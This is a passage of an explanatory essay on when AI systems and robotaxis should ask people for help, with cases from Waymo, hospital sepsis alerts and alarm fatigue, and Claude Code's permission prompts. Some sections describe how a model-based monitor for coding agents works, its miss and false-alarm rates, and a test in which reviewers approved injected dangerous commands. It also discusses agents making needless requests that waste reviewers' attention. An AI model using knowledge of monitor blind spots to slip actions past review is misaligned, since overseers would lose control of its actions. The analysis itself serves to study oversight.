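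More than 70% of the errors came from the search. In 39% of the errors, the chatbot did not find relevant material. In another 33%, it found a source on the same subject with different facts and answered from that. One question was what share of the world's merchant sailors come from India. The BBC's Hindi service had reported 7%, but the chatbot found an English-language industry site that gave 10% to 12%, and answered 10%.

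The audit also tested how models handled false premises. For four days, the researchers made a small factual change to each question from the US and Canadian service, such as attributing a statement to the wrong person. The four leading models had scored between 88% and 96% on the original questions. On the altered ones, Grok 4 scored 70% and GPT-5 scored 19%.

ChatGPT made the opposite mistake about Maduro by rejecting a true premise. Making a chatbot accept premises more readily would help with questions about real events after its cutoff but hurt with questions that have false premises. Checking the premise can help with both. Grok 4 explicitly flagged only 59% of the false premises, compared with 80% for Gemini 3 Pro. It still gave more correct answers (70% against 55%) because its searches often found the right facts.

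### What developers tell their models to do

Anthropic publishes its system prompts, the instructions that precede each conversation in its Claude apps. In the late 2025 prompts, it told Claude to give its most recent information about current events and warn that things might have changed. If Claude could not search, it was told not to confirm or deny claims about events after its training cutoff. In prompts from early 2026, Anthropic told Claude to search for current news without asking permission and to take particular care over events such as deaths and elections.

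Claude still began with a denial in WIRED's test, so such an instruction does not guarantee the behaviour. The instruction also works best when a question is clearly about recent events, so it may help less when an employer asks for the lead limit for factory workers, which does not seem like a question about the news.

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The 2025 versions rank five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. By that ranking, ChatGPT's reply about Maduro was the worst kind. But the escalation threshold depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which the ranking does not specify. OpenAI also instructs models in the Model Spec to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking the user. This is the cost rule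 without numbers, which each model's training has to supply.

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives more specific guidance for agents. Because waiting for a person can take a lot of time on long tasks, Anthropic tells Claude to look for ways to ask a question while it continues to work. Anthropic also says that a pause for human confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action.

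That last instruction depends on what the action would do, not on how confident the model is. An agent that always asks before deleting records will also ask when the rules on keeping records have changed without its knowledge. The agent does not have to detect the change, but the person who answers has to know about it. The drawback is that the agent also asks about every deletion for which the old rules still hold.

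### Waymo's cars in the San Francisco blackout

Waymo's driverless taxis already contact a remote operations team when they are unsure how to proceed on public roads. The operator advises the car on the safest action without taking over the steering, and the car then usually continues, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

On Saturday, December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco. Traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had about 1,000 driverless cars there, and many stopped at junctions with their hazard lights blinking, some in the middle. One resident told Fortune that five Waymos were crowding the junction outside his apartment. Mayor Daniel Lurie heard that Waymos were blocking emergency vehicles and phoned the company's chief executive to ask the company to take its cars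 off the road. Waymo suspended its service that evening and resumed it on Sunday afternoon.

At first, outside experts could only guess at the cause. Some told Axios they suspected that the blackout had interrupted the mobile network, leaving the cars unable to reach anyone. *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, by the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, suggested that the cars might have rejected the advice they received, or that Waymo might have managed the requests badly once there were more than its staff could handle.

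Waymo designs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that this is the safest choice. Waymo's own account, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, published on December 23, reports that this procedure had worked in smaller outages and that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. But so many cars asked for confirmation at once that a backlog formed. Some responses came late, and the waiting cars added to the congestion.

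A blackout is a temporary disruption rather than a structural break, and Waymo's cars already had a rule for dark signals. The case is therefore weak evidence about whether a system can notice that its training is out of date, but it shows what can happen when one event makes a whole fleet ask for help at once.

The harm done by a request for help is then no longer fixed. Suppose a mistake is normally 50 times as harmful as a request. The escalation threshold is 0.98, so a car with 95% confidence should request help. If a backlog makes each request five times as harmful, a mistake is only ten times as harmful as a request. The threshold falls to 0.90, and the same car should go ahead. A car that has no information about the backlog will still use the old threshold.

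A car that stops in a junction to wait for human input blocks other traffic, unlike a chatbot waiting for an answer. Smith writes that a car that pauses in an active lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower category of automation than one that keeps moving safely or reaches a safe stop. Some of the stopped Waymos were blocking other Waymos, so staff might have had to free particular cars first, which is hard for a system that treats each car's request separately.

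Waymo's remedy was to send its cars information about regional power outages so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution in its early days and now considered them unsuited to the size of its fleet, which suggests that it regarded many of the requests as needless. Outsiders cannot calculate the rate of needless escalation because Waymo did not publish the number of requests, how long the cars waited, or how often staff told a car to do something other than what it had planned.

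The remedy also gives the cars reports of power outages, so they can distinguish a broken traffic light from a citywide blackout, which can look the same at a single junction. But these reports cover only the kind of event that Waymo has now experienced. An earthquake can darken the same signals and also damage the road, so a car that now handles dark signals more decisively might then have good reason to ask for human input.

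Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, blamed an "operational management failure" and told Fortune that the cars' software did not appear to have failed. He said Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once and should have suspended the service as soon as the trouble began.

His criticism suggests that operators could also use requests to detect citywide events. Each request indicated only that one car was unsure about one junction, but a sudden rise in requests from across the city was evidence that conditions had changed everywhere. An operator that monitors the total can respond to the event itself instead of answering the cars one at a time.

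### Closed freeways

In 2026, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove into freeway construction zones. The table lists the entries for which Waymo or California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) gave a number. For April, Waymo counted events, not cars.

| Date | Place | Number | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 11 | Phoenix | 1 event | Drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction |
| April 19 | Phoenix | 5 events | The same |
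| May 18 | San Francisco Bay Area | 7 cars | Drove between cones into lanes with active construction |
| November 5 | Route 101 near Burlingame, California | 3 cars | Entered an active construction closure |

The first three rows come from *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator. The recall covered 3,871 cars. Waymo gives two causes, which could occur together. A car might fail to recognise the construction zone, or it might give too much priority to avoiding another hazard on the freeway.

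Construction changes the right action on a road the car may have driven many times. Signs and cones marked these closures, so the change was visible. Similarly, the agent in the CoinRun experiment could see that the coin had moved but ran past it. The cause may be quite different, however, since Waymo does not describe what its software represented.

The recall notice does not state whether any car asked for help before it entered a construction zone. A car would have had no reason to ask about a closure it had not recognised, though it might have had one if it had noticed the cones but was avoiding something else. Waymo does not say how many cars did this. As part of the remedy, the company enabled more remote assistance for cars that have already entered a construction zone. It also improved its cars' recognition of these zones, made them slow down when they detect that they may be in one,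 and changed its operations to better identify planned closures. As with the blackout, some of the information about the change had to come from outside the car.

Waymo updated its whole driverless fleet by June 29. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that the company began to resume freeway operations on June 25 and gradually brought back freeway rides from late July. The November entries followed, along with an incident in which a Waymo tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. On November 11, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California's freeways. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a DMV spokesperson cited repeated entries into zones where construction workers were present. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets and said the recent incidents had caused no collisions or injuries.

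It is unclear whether any of the cars asked for help in November. Waymo filed two more recalls that month, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic. The company was still developing a remedy for the closed lanes, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*.

An earlier recall covered Waymo cars that could slow down without stopping when they detected a flooded lane they might not be able to cross on a faster road, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The car had already detected a reason to stop or ask for human input, but its software did not respond correctly, so better detection would not fix the problem.

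Waymo's overall safety record does not show whether its cars ask for help when they should. Sataua reports the company's finding that, over more than 270 million driverless miles, its cars were in 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers. That is strong evidence about ordinary driving, but a fleet with an excellent average can still fail in rare conditions. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, points out that Waymo keeps changing its software and cars, so data from older miles may not apply to the current system.

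After the blackout, Waymo made its cars more willing to act without confirmation, but after the freeway closures it made them more cautious and gave them more access to remote help. Adjusting one overall level of caution would have eased one problem and worsened the other. Waymo instead gave the cars more information about each situation, although this did not prevent them from entering freeway closures again.

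### Hospital alerts during the COVID-19 pandemic

Some systems do little except alert people. Many American hospitals use a model from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model scores patients from their medical records, and staff receive an alert when a score passes a threshold.

Wong and colleagues counted these alerts in 24 US hospitals for a 2021 research letter in *JAMA Network Open*. When the pandemic arrived, daily alerts rose by 43% even though the number of patients fell by 35%, so there were about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient (1.43/0.65). The share of patients who set off an alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%.

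These counts do not show how many of the additional alerts were false. Some of the increase may have been justified, because hospitals had postponed routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average, and COVID-19 can lead to sepsis. But staff still had to deal with more than twice as many alerts per patient in the first weeks of the pandemic.

The University of Michigan Hospital switched off its sepsis-alert model in April 2020 because the model was producing spurious alerts, according to a 2021 letter by Finlayson and colleagues in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Fever had been a useful sign of bacterial infection, but during the pandemic it could also be a sign of COVID-19. This change in the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis is an example of concept shift. The mix of patients changed at the same time.

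The model could not report that its training no longer applied. People at the hospital recognised the problem, and a committee responsible for clinical AI decided to deactivate the model. The change had visibly altered the model's output, a sign that an employer asking about the lead limit would not have. A hospital can monitor its alert rate every day without knowing which patients have sepsis. If the pandemic had made the model miss more cases without changing the number of alerts, the daily count would not have shown the problem.

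Deactivating the model stopped any correct alerts as well as the spurious ones, so the staff had to find every case of sepsis without its help.

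## What asking costs the people who are asked

Hospital staff who leave on an alarm that often goes off needlessly have to check every alert to find the few that matter. People who answer requests from AI models face the same problem, and it gets worse the less often the models' training is actually out of date.

### Rare breaks and many requests

Suppose models handle a million tasks, and their training is out of date for 1,000 of them. A detector catches 95% of those 1,000 and wrongly flags 5% of the other tasks, all of which the models would have got right. This produces 950 justified requests for human input and 49,950 needless ones. Fewer than 2% of the 50,900 requests are justified, although the detector is right 95% of the time on both kinds of task. At two minutes per request, answering them all takes nearly 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one person.

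If breaks affect a share r of tasks, and the detector catches a share d of them and wrongly flags a share f of the rest, then

share of requests that are justified = rd / (rd + (1 − r)f).

When r is small, f matters far more than d. Catching every break instead of 95% would add only 50 justified requests. The table shows the effect of lowering the false-alarm rate while the detector still catches 95% of breaks.

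| False-alarm rate | Needless requests | All requests | Share justified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,950 | 50,900 | 1.9% |
| 1% | 9,990 | 10,940 | 8.7% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 1,949 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 1,050 | 90% |

About half the requests are justified only when the false-alarm rate is down to 0.1%, a fiftieth of the original rate.

A second check before asking can remove many false alarms. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one for a related task, detecting dangerous actions that a coding agent's user has not authorised. A fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions. When a model then reasoned about each flagged action, that rate fell to 0.4%, but the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, in a small set of 52. At these rates, the second check would cut the requests in the example from about 85,800 to 4,800 and raise the share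 that were justified from 1% to 17%, but it would also increase the number of missed breaks from 66 to 170.

Those rates may not carry over to outdated training. A model can often work out that a command is harmless by thinking longer. But when it rechecks a question about a legal limit that has changed, it still has only the old limit, so it may dismiss a correct flag.

### Alarm fatigue in hospitals

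Hospital staff have long dealt with alarms that are mostly false. In *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, Drew, Harris and colleagues (2014) recorded every monitor alarm for 461 patients in five intensive care units over 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million alarms, including about 382,000 audible ones, or 187 audible alarms per bed per day. Four nurse scientists reviewed 12,671 heart rhythm alarms and judged 88.8% of them false. Even among the 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast and potentially dangerous rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to treat.

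People who hear mostly false alarms may stop reacting to them, which is known as alarm fatigue. Drew and colleagues mention a hospital patient whose heart stopped after several low-heart-rate alarms. Nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing the alarms, and federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the patient's death.

*Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* reports a video study of whether nurses at a children's hospital responded more slowly after many pointless alarms. The researchers filmed 36 nurses over 40 sessions, 210 hours in all, and timed how long a nurse outside the room took to check on a child after a potentially critical alarm. On the general ward, only 1% of alarms called for any action. In the researchers' statistical model, the response time was 7.7 minutes when the child's monitors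 had given fewer than 30 pointless alarms in the previous two hours, and 15.6 minutes when they had given 80 or more.

The median response was no slower after many pointless alarms (8.3 minutes) than after few (9.8 minutes). But the slowest quarter of responses took at least 58 minutes after many pointless alarms, compared with at least 18 minutes after few. An operator who monitors only the typical response time to a model's requests could miss such delays. The evidence is limited because only 58 ward alarms followed 80 or more pointless ones, and the researchers could not adjust for how busy the nurses were.

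Nurses ignore some alarms more than others. HealthDay's *Chronic Alarm Fatigue Key Determinant of Response Time* (2017) reports a video study of 38 nurses in which 50 of 11,745 alarms were critical, and the nurses responded to those 50 in about a minute on average. People can evidently put urgent alarms first when they can tell which ones are urgent, so a model's request should include what will happen if nobody answers.

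Alarm fatigue could happen because people get used to an alert over time or because they get too many alerts at once. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues compared these explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), using records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners. Over three and a half years, the clinicians received nearly 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, and by 10% with each 5-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient. The number of visits a clinician handled had no detectable effect, and acceptance of six new reminders did not decline over time.

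If an extra reminder causes the 30% drop in acceptance, it can reduce the total number of reminders that clinicians act on. Suppose a clinician gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them, or 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder, the rate falls to 14% and the total to 0.56. But Ancker and colleagues compared different clinicians and did not test the effect of removing reminders. It is also not a mistake to ignore a useless reminder. Still, their results suggest that efforts to reduce the number of requests should start with repeated ones.

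Batching, or combining several requests into one, is another way to reduce interruptions. A doctor interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* wanted a single alert when all of a patient's blood tests were back. Hospital staff in that study also reported quickly dismissing alerts that came at a bad moment, such as when they had opened a patient's chart for another purpose. Batching makes the first question wait for the last, so it suits questions that are not urgent.

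### Approving an agent's every step

By default, Claude Code used to ask for permission before running a command or changing a file, unless the user had set up exceptions. Like a model that always asks, it did this regardless of how confident the model was. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests. The approval rate alone doesn't show that users were careless, because nearly all the requests may have been safe to approve.

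Anthropic tested whether people notice a dangerous command when they are asked to approve it. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Auto mode, in which a model instead of a person reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89% of the same commands.

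Fatigue explains only part of this failure, because the testers approved about five in six dangerous commands even early on. Some may have trusted the agent's proposal without checking it, which psychologists call automation bias. They may also have been less careful than usual because a mistake in the test environment could not damage their own projects. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that constant confirmation makes people careless, but points out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the commands through.

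If people reviewed a model's requests this carelessly, most breaks would get past them too. In the million-task example, reviewers who caught 13.6% of the 950 flagged breaks would stop 129, and reviewers who caught 5% would stop about 48.

People seem to pay more attention to some requests than others. Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Plans may contain more to disagree with than single commands do, but a plan also combines many steps into one decision while changing course is still easy. It can also list the assumptions behind the work, such as which legal limit applies, which helps when the model's training is out of date.

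Users who tire of requests may also turn them off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users still supervised the agent by interrupting it, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. But to interrupt at the right moment, a user has to notice the problem without a prompt from the agent.

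The same study found that, in 500,000 sessions, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. In a separate sample of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches, 13% to clarify a vague request and 12% to get missing passwords or access. Anthropic's list of common reasons does not include concern that the model's knowledge might be out of date. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the questions may be unnecessary and that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

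### Several agents and one person

People increasingly supervise several agents at once, so a question from one agent can delay the answers to the others. Wang, Liu and Wang analyse this as a scheduling problem in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026). Each agent has a task and lacks one piece of information, such as the longest delivery time a buyer will accept. In each period, it can search old records for the answer, do parts of the task that don't depend on it, or wait. It can also send a question to the one person all the agents share, who is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. If a search succeeds before the person answers, the agent withdraws its question. Delays, searches, interruptions and answers all carry penalties, and the aim is to minimise the total.

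Searching becomes less worthwhile with each failure. Let p be the probability that the records contain the answer, and α the probability that one search finds it if they do. After k failed searches, the next one succeeds with probability

pα(1 − α)^k / (1 − p + p(1 − α)^k).

Suppose the records have a 60% chance of containing the answer (p = 0.6), and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it is there (α = 0.5). The first search then has a 30% chance of success. After four failures, the next search has only a 4% chance, because the records probably don't contain the answer.

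An agent with other work to do might seem to have less reason to ask, but Wang and colleagues prove that it can be better off asking sooner. Suppose each interruption, each answer and each period of delay costs 1, and a search costs 0.1. The person is available half the time, and there is a 50% chance that the records contain the answer, in which case a single search finds it. An agent that asks at once still searches if the person turns out to be unavailable. Under these assumptions, the expected costs are:

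| | Search first, ask only if that fails | Ask at once |
|---|---|---|
| No other work left | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period of other work left | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with nothing else to do should search first. An agent with other work left should ask at once, because it can work while the person answers, whereas searching would take time away from that work. The person then has a 75% chance of having to answer, up from 50%. So an agent that asks more questions is not necessarily wasting people's time. A score such as Ask-F1, which is based on which questions are relevant, does not measure this effect of timing.

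The best order for answering questions also depends on all the tasks together. In one example, the person is always available. Task A is urgent, and its records have a 75% chance of containing the answer. Task B is less urgent, and its records have only a 10% chance. If these are the only tasks, the person should answer A first. But if there is also a task C, which is even less urgent and which only the person can resolve, the person should answer B first while an AI model searches A's records. That search will probably succeed and leave the person free for C. No priority score calculated from each task separately can give the right order in both cases, so a central system has to coordinate the questions.

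Wang and colleagues compared several rules on 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks. Always asking without searching did 31% worse than the best possible policy on average. The gap was 6% when the person was always available and 60% when the person was available a quarter of the time. Working until stuck, searching once and then asking did 43% worse than the best policy, partly because it delayed questions that the person could have answered at once. Their method, which estimates how much each pair of tasks delays the other, came within 0.07% of the best policy.

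In the model, agents know what they are missing and searches never return a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a real record can be outdated. After a change in the law, a search of a company's old files could find the old limit on lead, and the agent would withdraw its question. Searching first helps only if the agent checks sources recent enough to include the change.

The agents in this model also never act on a guess. Real agents could act on one when the work is easy to undo. For example, an agent could draft a safety report using the limit it learned in training, mark the figure as unconfirmed, and send the report only after someone answers. If the limit has changed, the draft only needs to be corrected.

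### When every copy asks at once

The model also assumes that the information one agent lacks is unrelated to what the others lack. This fails when a break affects an AI model that many people use, because all its copies have the same training and go out of date together.

A team large enough for the average number of requests can be far too small when a break occurs. Suppose a team can answer 100 requests an hour and usually gets 60. If a break adds 400 requests in one hour, 360 are still unanswered after that hour. The team can clear only 40 of these an hour while keeping up with its usual requests, so it needs another nine hours to catch up, even if the break causes no further requests. Waymo's staff faced a surge of this kind during the San Francisco blackout.

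One response is to make the agents ask less when staff are busy. Wang and colleagues mention that OpenTable, a restaurant-booking company, uses customer-service agents whose escalation thresholds can change when staffing is tight. This makes sense when the extra requests are routine, but after a break they are more likely to be justified, and the same adjustment would suppress them.

If hundreds of requests have the same cause, one answer may be enough for all of them. An operator can send a single alert to an expert and pass the answer on to every copy of the model. If 190 agents ask about the same legal limit, spending two minutes on each request would take more than six hours. An expert could instead spend an hour checking the law, which would still save more than five hours. The extra care is worthwhile because a wrong answer would also reach every copy.

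Drew and colleagues suggest a similar change for hospital monitors. A patient with persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, can set off the same alarm again and again. They recommend that the alarm sound only when the fibrillation starts or stops.

Comparing requests across the fleet can also reduce false alarms. Suppose 200 tasks concern the same legal limit. A detector with the rates used at the start would flag about 10 of them if the limit is unchanged and about 190 if it has changed. If false alarms are independent, an operator who alerts an expert only after 50 flags would almost never do so needlessly. But they may not be independent, because identical copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. The first 50 flagged tasks would also have to wait or go ahead with the old answer, and a rare kind of task might never produce 50 flags.

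### Whether the person knows better

Asking a person is useful only if they are more likely than the model to be right. Researchers call training a model to make this comparison "learning to defer". Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most such methods assume the person's accuracy never changes. They cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning but 71.7% in the late morning.

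Mou and colleagues' system tracks whether the person's recent answers were right and uses this record when deciding whether to hand over a case. In tests on photographs, chest X-rays and hate speech, it outperformed methods that ignore changes in the person's accuracy, although the people in these tests were simulated. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models a person whose accuracy first improves with practice and then declines as cases accumulate. In this model, only cases sent to the person add to fatigue, so each request affects the accuracy of later answers.

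If a request costs $20 and a mistake costs $200, as before, a rise in the person's error rate from 5% to 16% lowers the escalation threshold from 85% to 74% confidence. A model that still uses the 85% threshold will ask when its confidence is between 74% and 85%, even though acting would be better.

Mou and colleagues assume that the person changes but the right answers stay the same. When a model's training is out of date, the right answers have changed too, and the person's experience may be just as outdated. The record of the person's accuracy can also mislead, because if the system scores answers against an old answer key, someone who gives the new correct answer will seem unreliable and receive fewer cases.

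Users know best how their own aims have changed, but the right person to ask about a changed fact is someone who follows the subject or has time to check it. People may answer "Is 70 still correct?" from memory. They are more likely to check the current law if the request gives the model's training cutoff and asks them to look for later changes.

### Handing the case to a stronger model

A model could save people's time by asking a stronger model first. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) analyses a junior model that estimates, while it is still writing, whether its finished answer will be right, and can hand the task to a senior model at any point. Once the junior has finished its answer, the choice follows the cost rule for a fallible helper. If the senior is right 95% of the time, a handover costs $1 and a mistake costs $200, the junior should hand over when its chance of being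 right is below 94.5%. Handing over earlier also saves the cost of the remaining work, so the best policy weighs that saving against the extra evidence that waiting can provide about whether the answer will be right.

Shaikh tested a simplified version on programming tasks, with a 1.5-billion-parameter model as the junior and a 7-billion-parameter model as the senior. At equal cost, handing over partway through the junior's answer did better than waiting for the full answer before choosing. The junior's estimate also became more informative as it wrote. The test did not confirm a third prediction that Shaikh had registered in advance.

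Shaikh calls confident wrong answers the main obstacle, since a junior model with high confidence in a wrong answer won't hand the question over. The analysis also assumes that the senior model's accuracy doesn't depend on the junior's uncertainty signals. Outdated training can violate this assumption, because both models may have learned the same outdated fact. Suppose the senior is right on 95% of ordinary questions but only 5% of those whose answers have changed. A junior that correctly flags a possible change and hands the question over will usually get the old answer back. An operator might take the two models' agreement as confirmation.

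A senior model is more useful if its training data are newer. Claude Haiku 4.5, with a stated cutoff of February 2025, could ask Claude Fable 5.1, with a cutoff of June 2026, about a law that changed in early 2026. Neither model's training data would cover a change in July 2026. For such changes, a weaker model with a good search tool may help more than a stronger model without one.

Auto mode similarly has a model review actions in place of a person. It brings in the user when the agent is stuck, which means three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session. This saves users a great deal of attention, but the reviewing model checks for dangerous or unauthorised actions, and an action that became illegal after its training data ended may seem to be neither.

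### When errors cannot be undone

Needless requests may be a small burden compared with an irreversible mistake. Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Auditable Decision Models with Learned Abstention and Real-Time Steering*, makes a version of this argument for a model that can answer yes, no or "to be determined". A wrong yes or no may trigger an action that the evidence doesn't support, whereas a needless deferral usually just leads to a review. A needless request still ends with an answer, but abstention training can make a model withhold answers it would have got right.

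The million-task example shows when this argument holds. At $20 each, the 50,900 requests cost about $1.02 million. If the model would get every break wrong and the person gets every one right, the requests are worthwhile when a mistake costs more than about $1,070. If each mistake did $100,000 of damage, the requests would prevent $95 million of it. So a detector can be worth using even if 98% of its requests are needless. But if reviewers caught only 13.6% of the flagged breaks, as in Anthropic's test, the requests would be worthwhile only when a mistake costs more than about $7,900.

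Needless requests also make people less likely to notice a serious problem. Suppose 50 of them lower a reviewer's chance of catching one dangerous command from 17% to 5%. If that command would do $10,000 of damage, the expected loss rises by $1,200, or $24 per needless request, which is more than the $20 of labour. If it would do $100,000 of damage, each needless request adds $240 to the expected loss. High stakes therefore justify more requests about serious actions, but also make needless requests about minor ones more expensive.

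Operators can deal with this by setting thresholds according to the stakes. Chandrasekaran's system lets them send more high-risk cases to review without retraining the model. The share of actions that need this review may be small. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of nearly a million sampled actions by agents on its public platform were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

An action that is easy to undo on a computer can still cause permanent harm elsewhere. Anyone can correct an outdated lead limit in a document in seconds, but if nobody notices it for years, correcting it will not undo a worker's exposure to lead.
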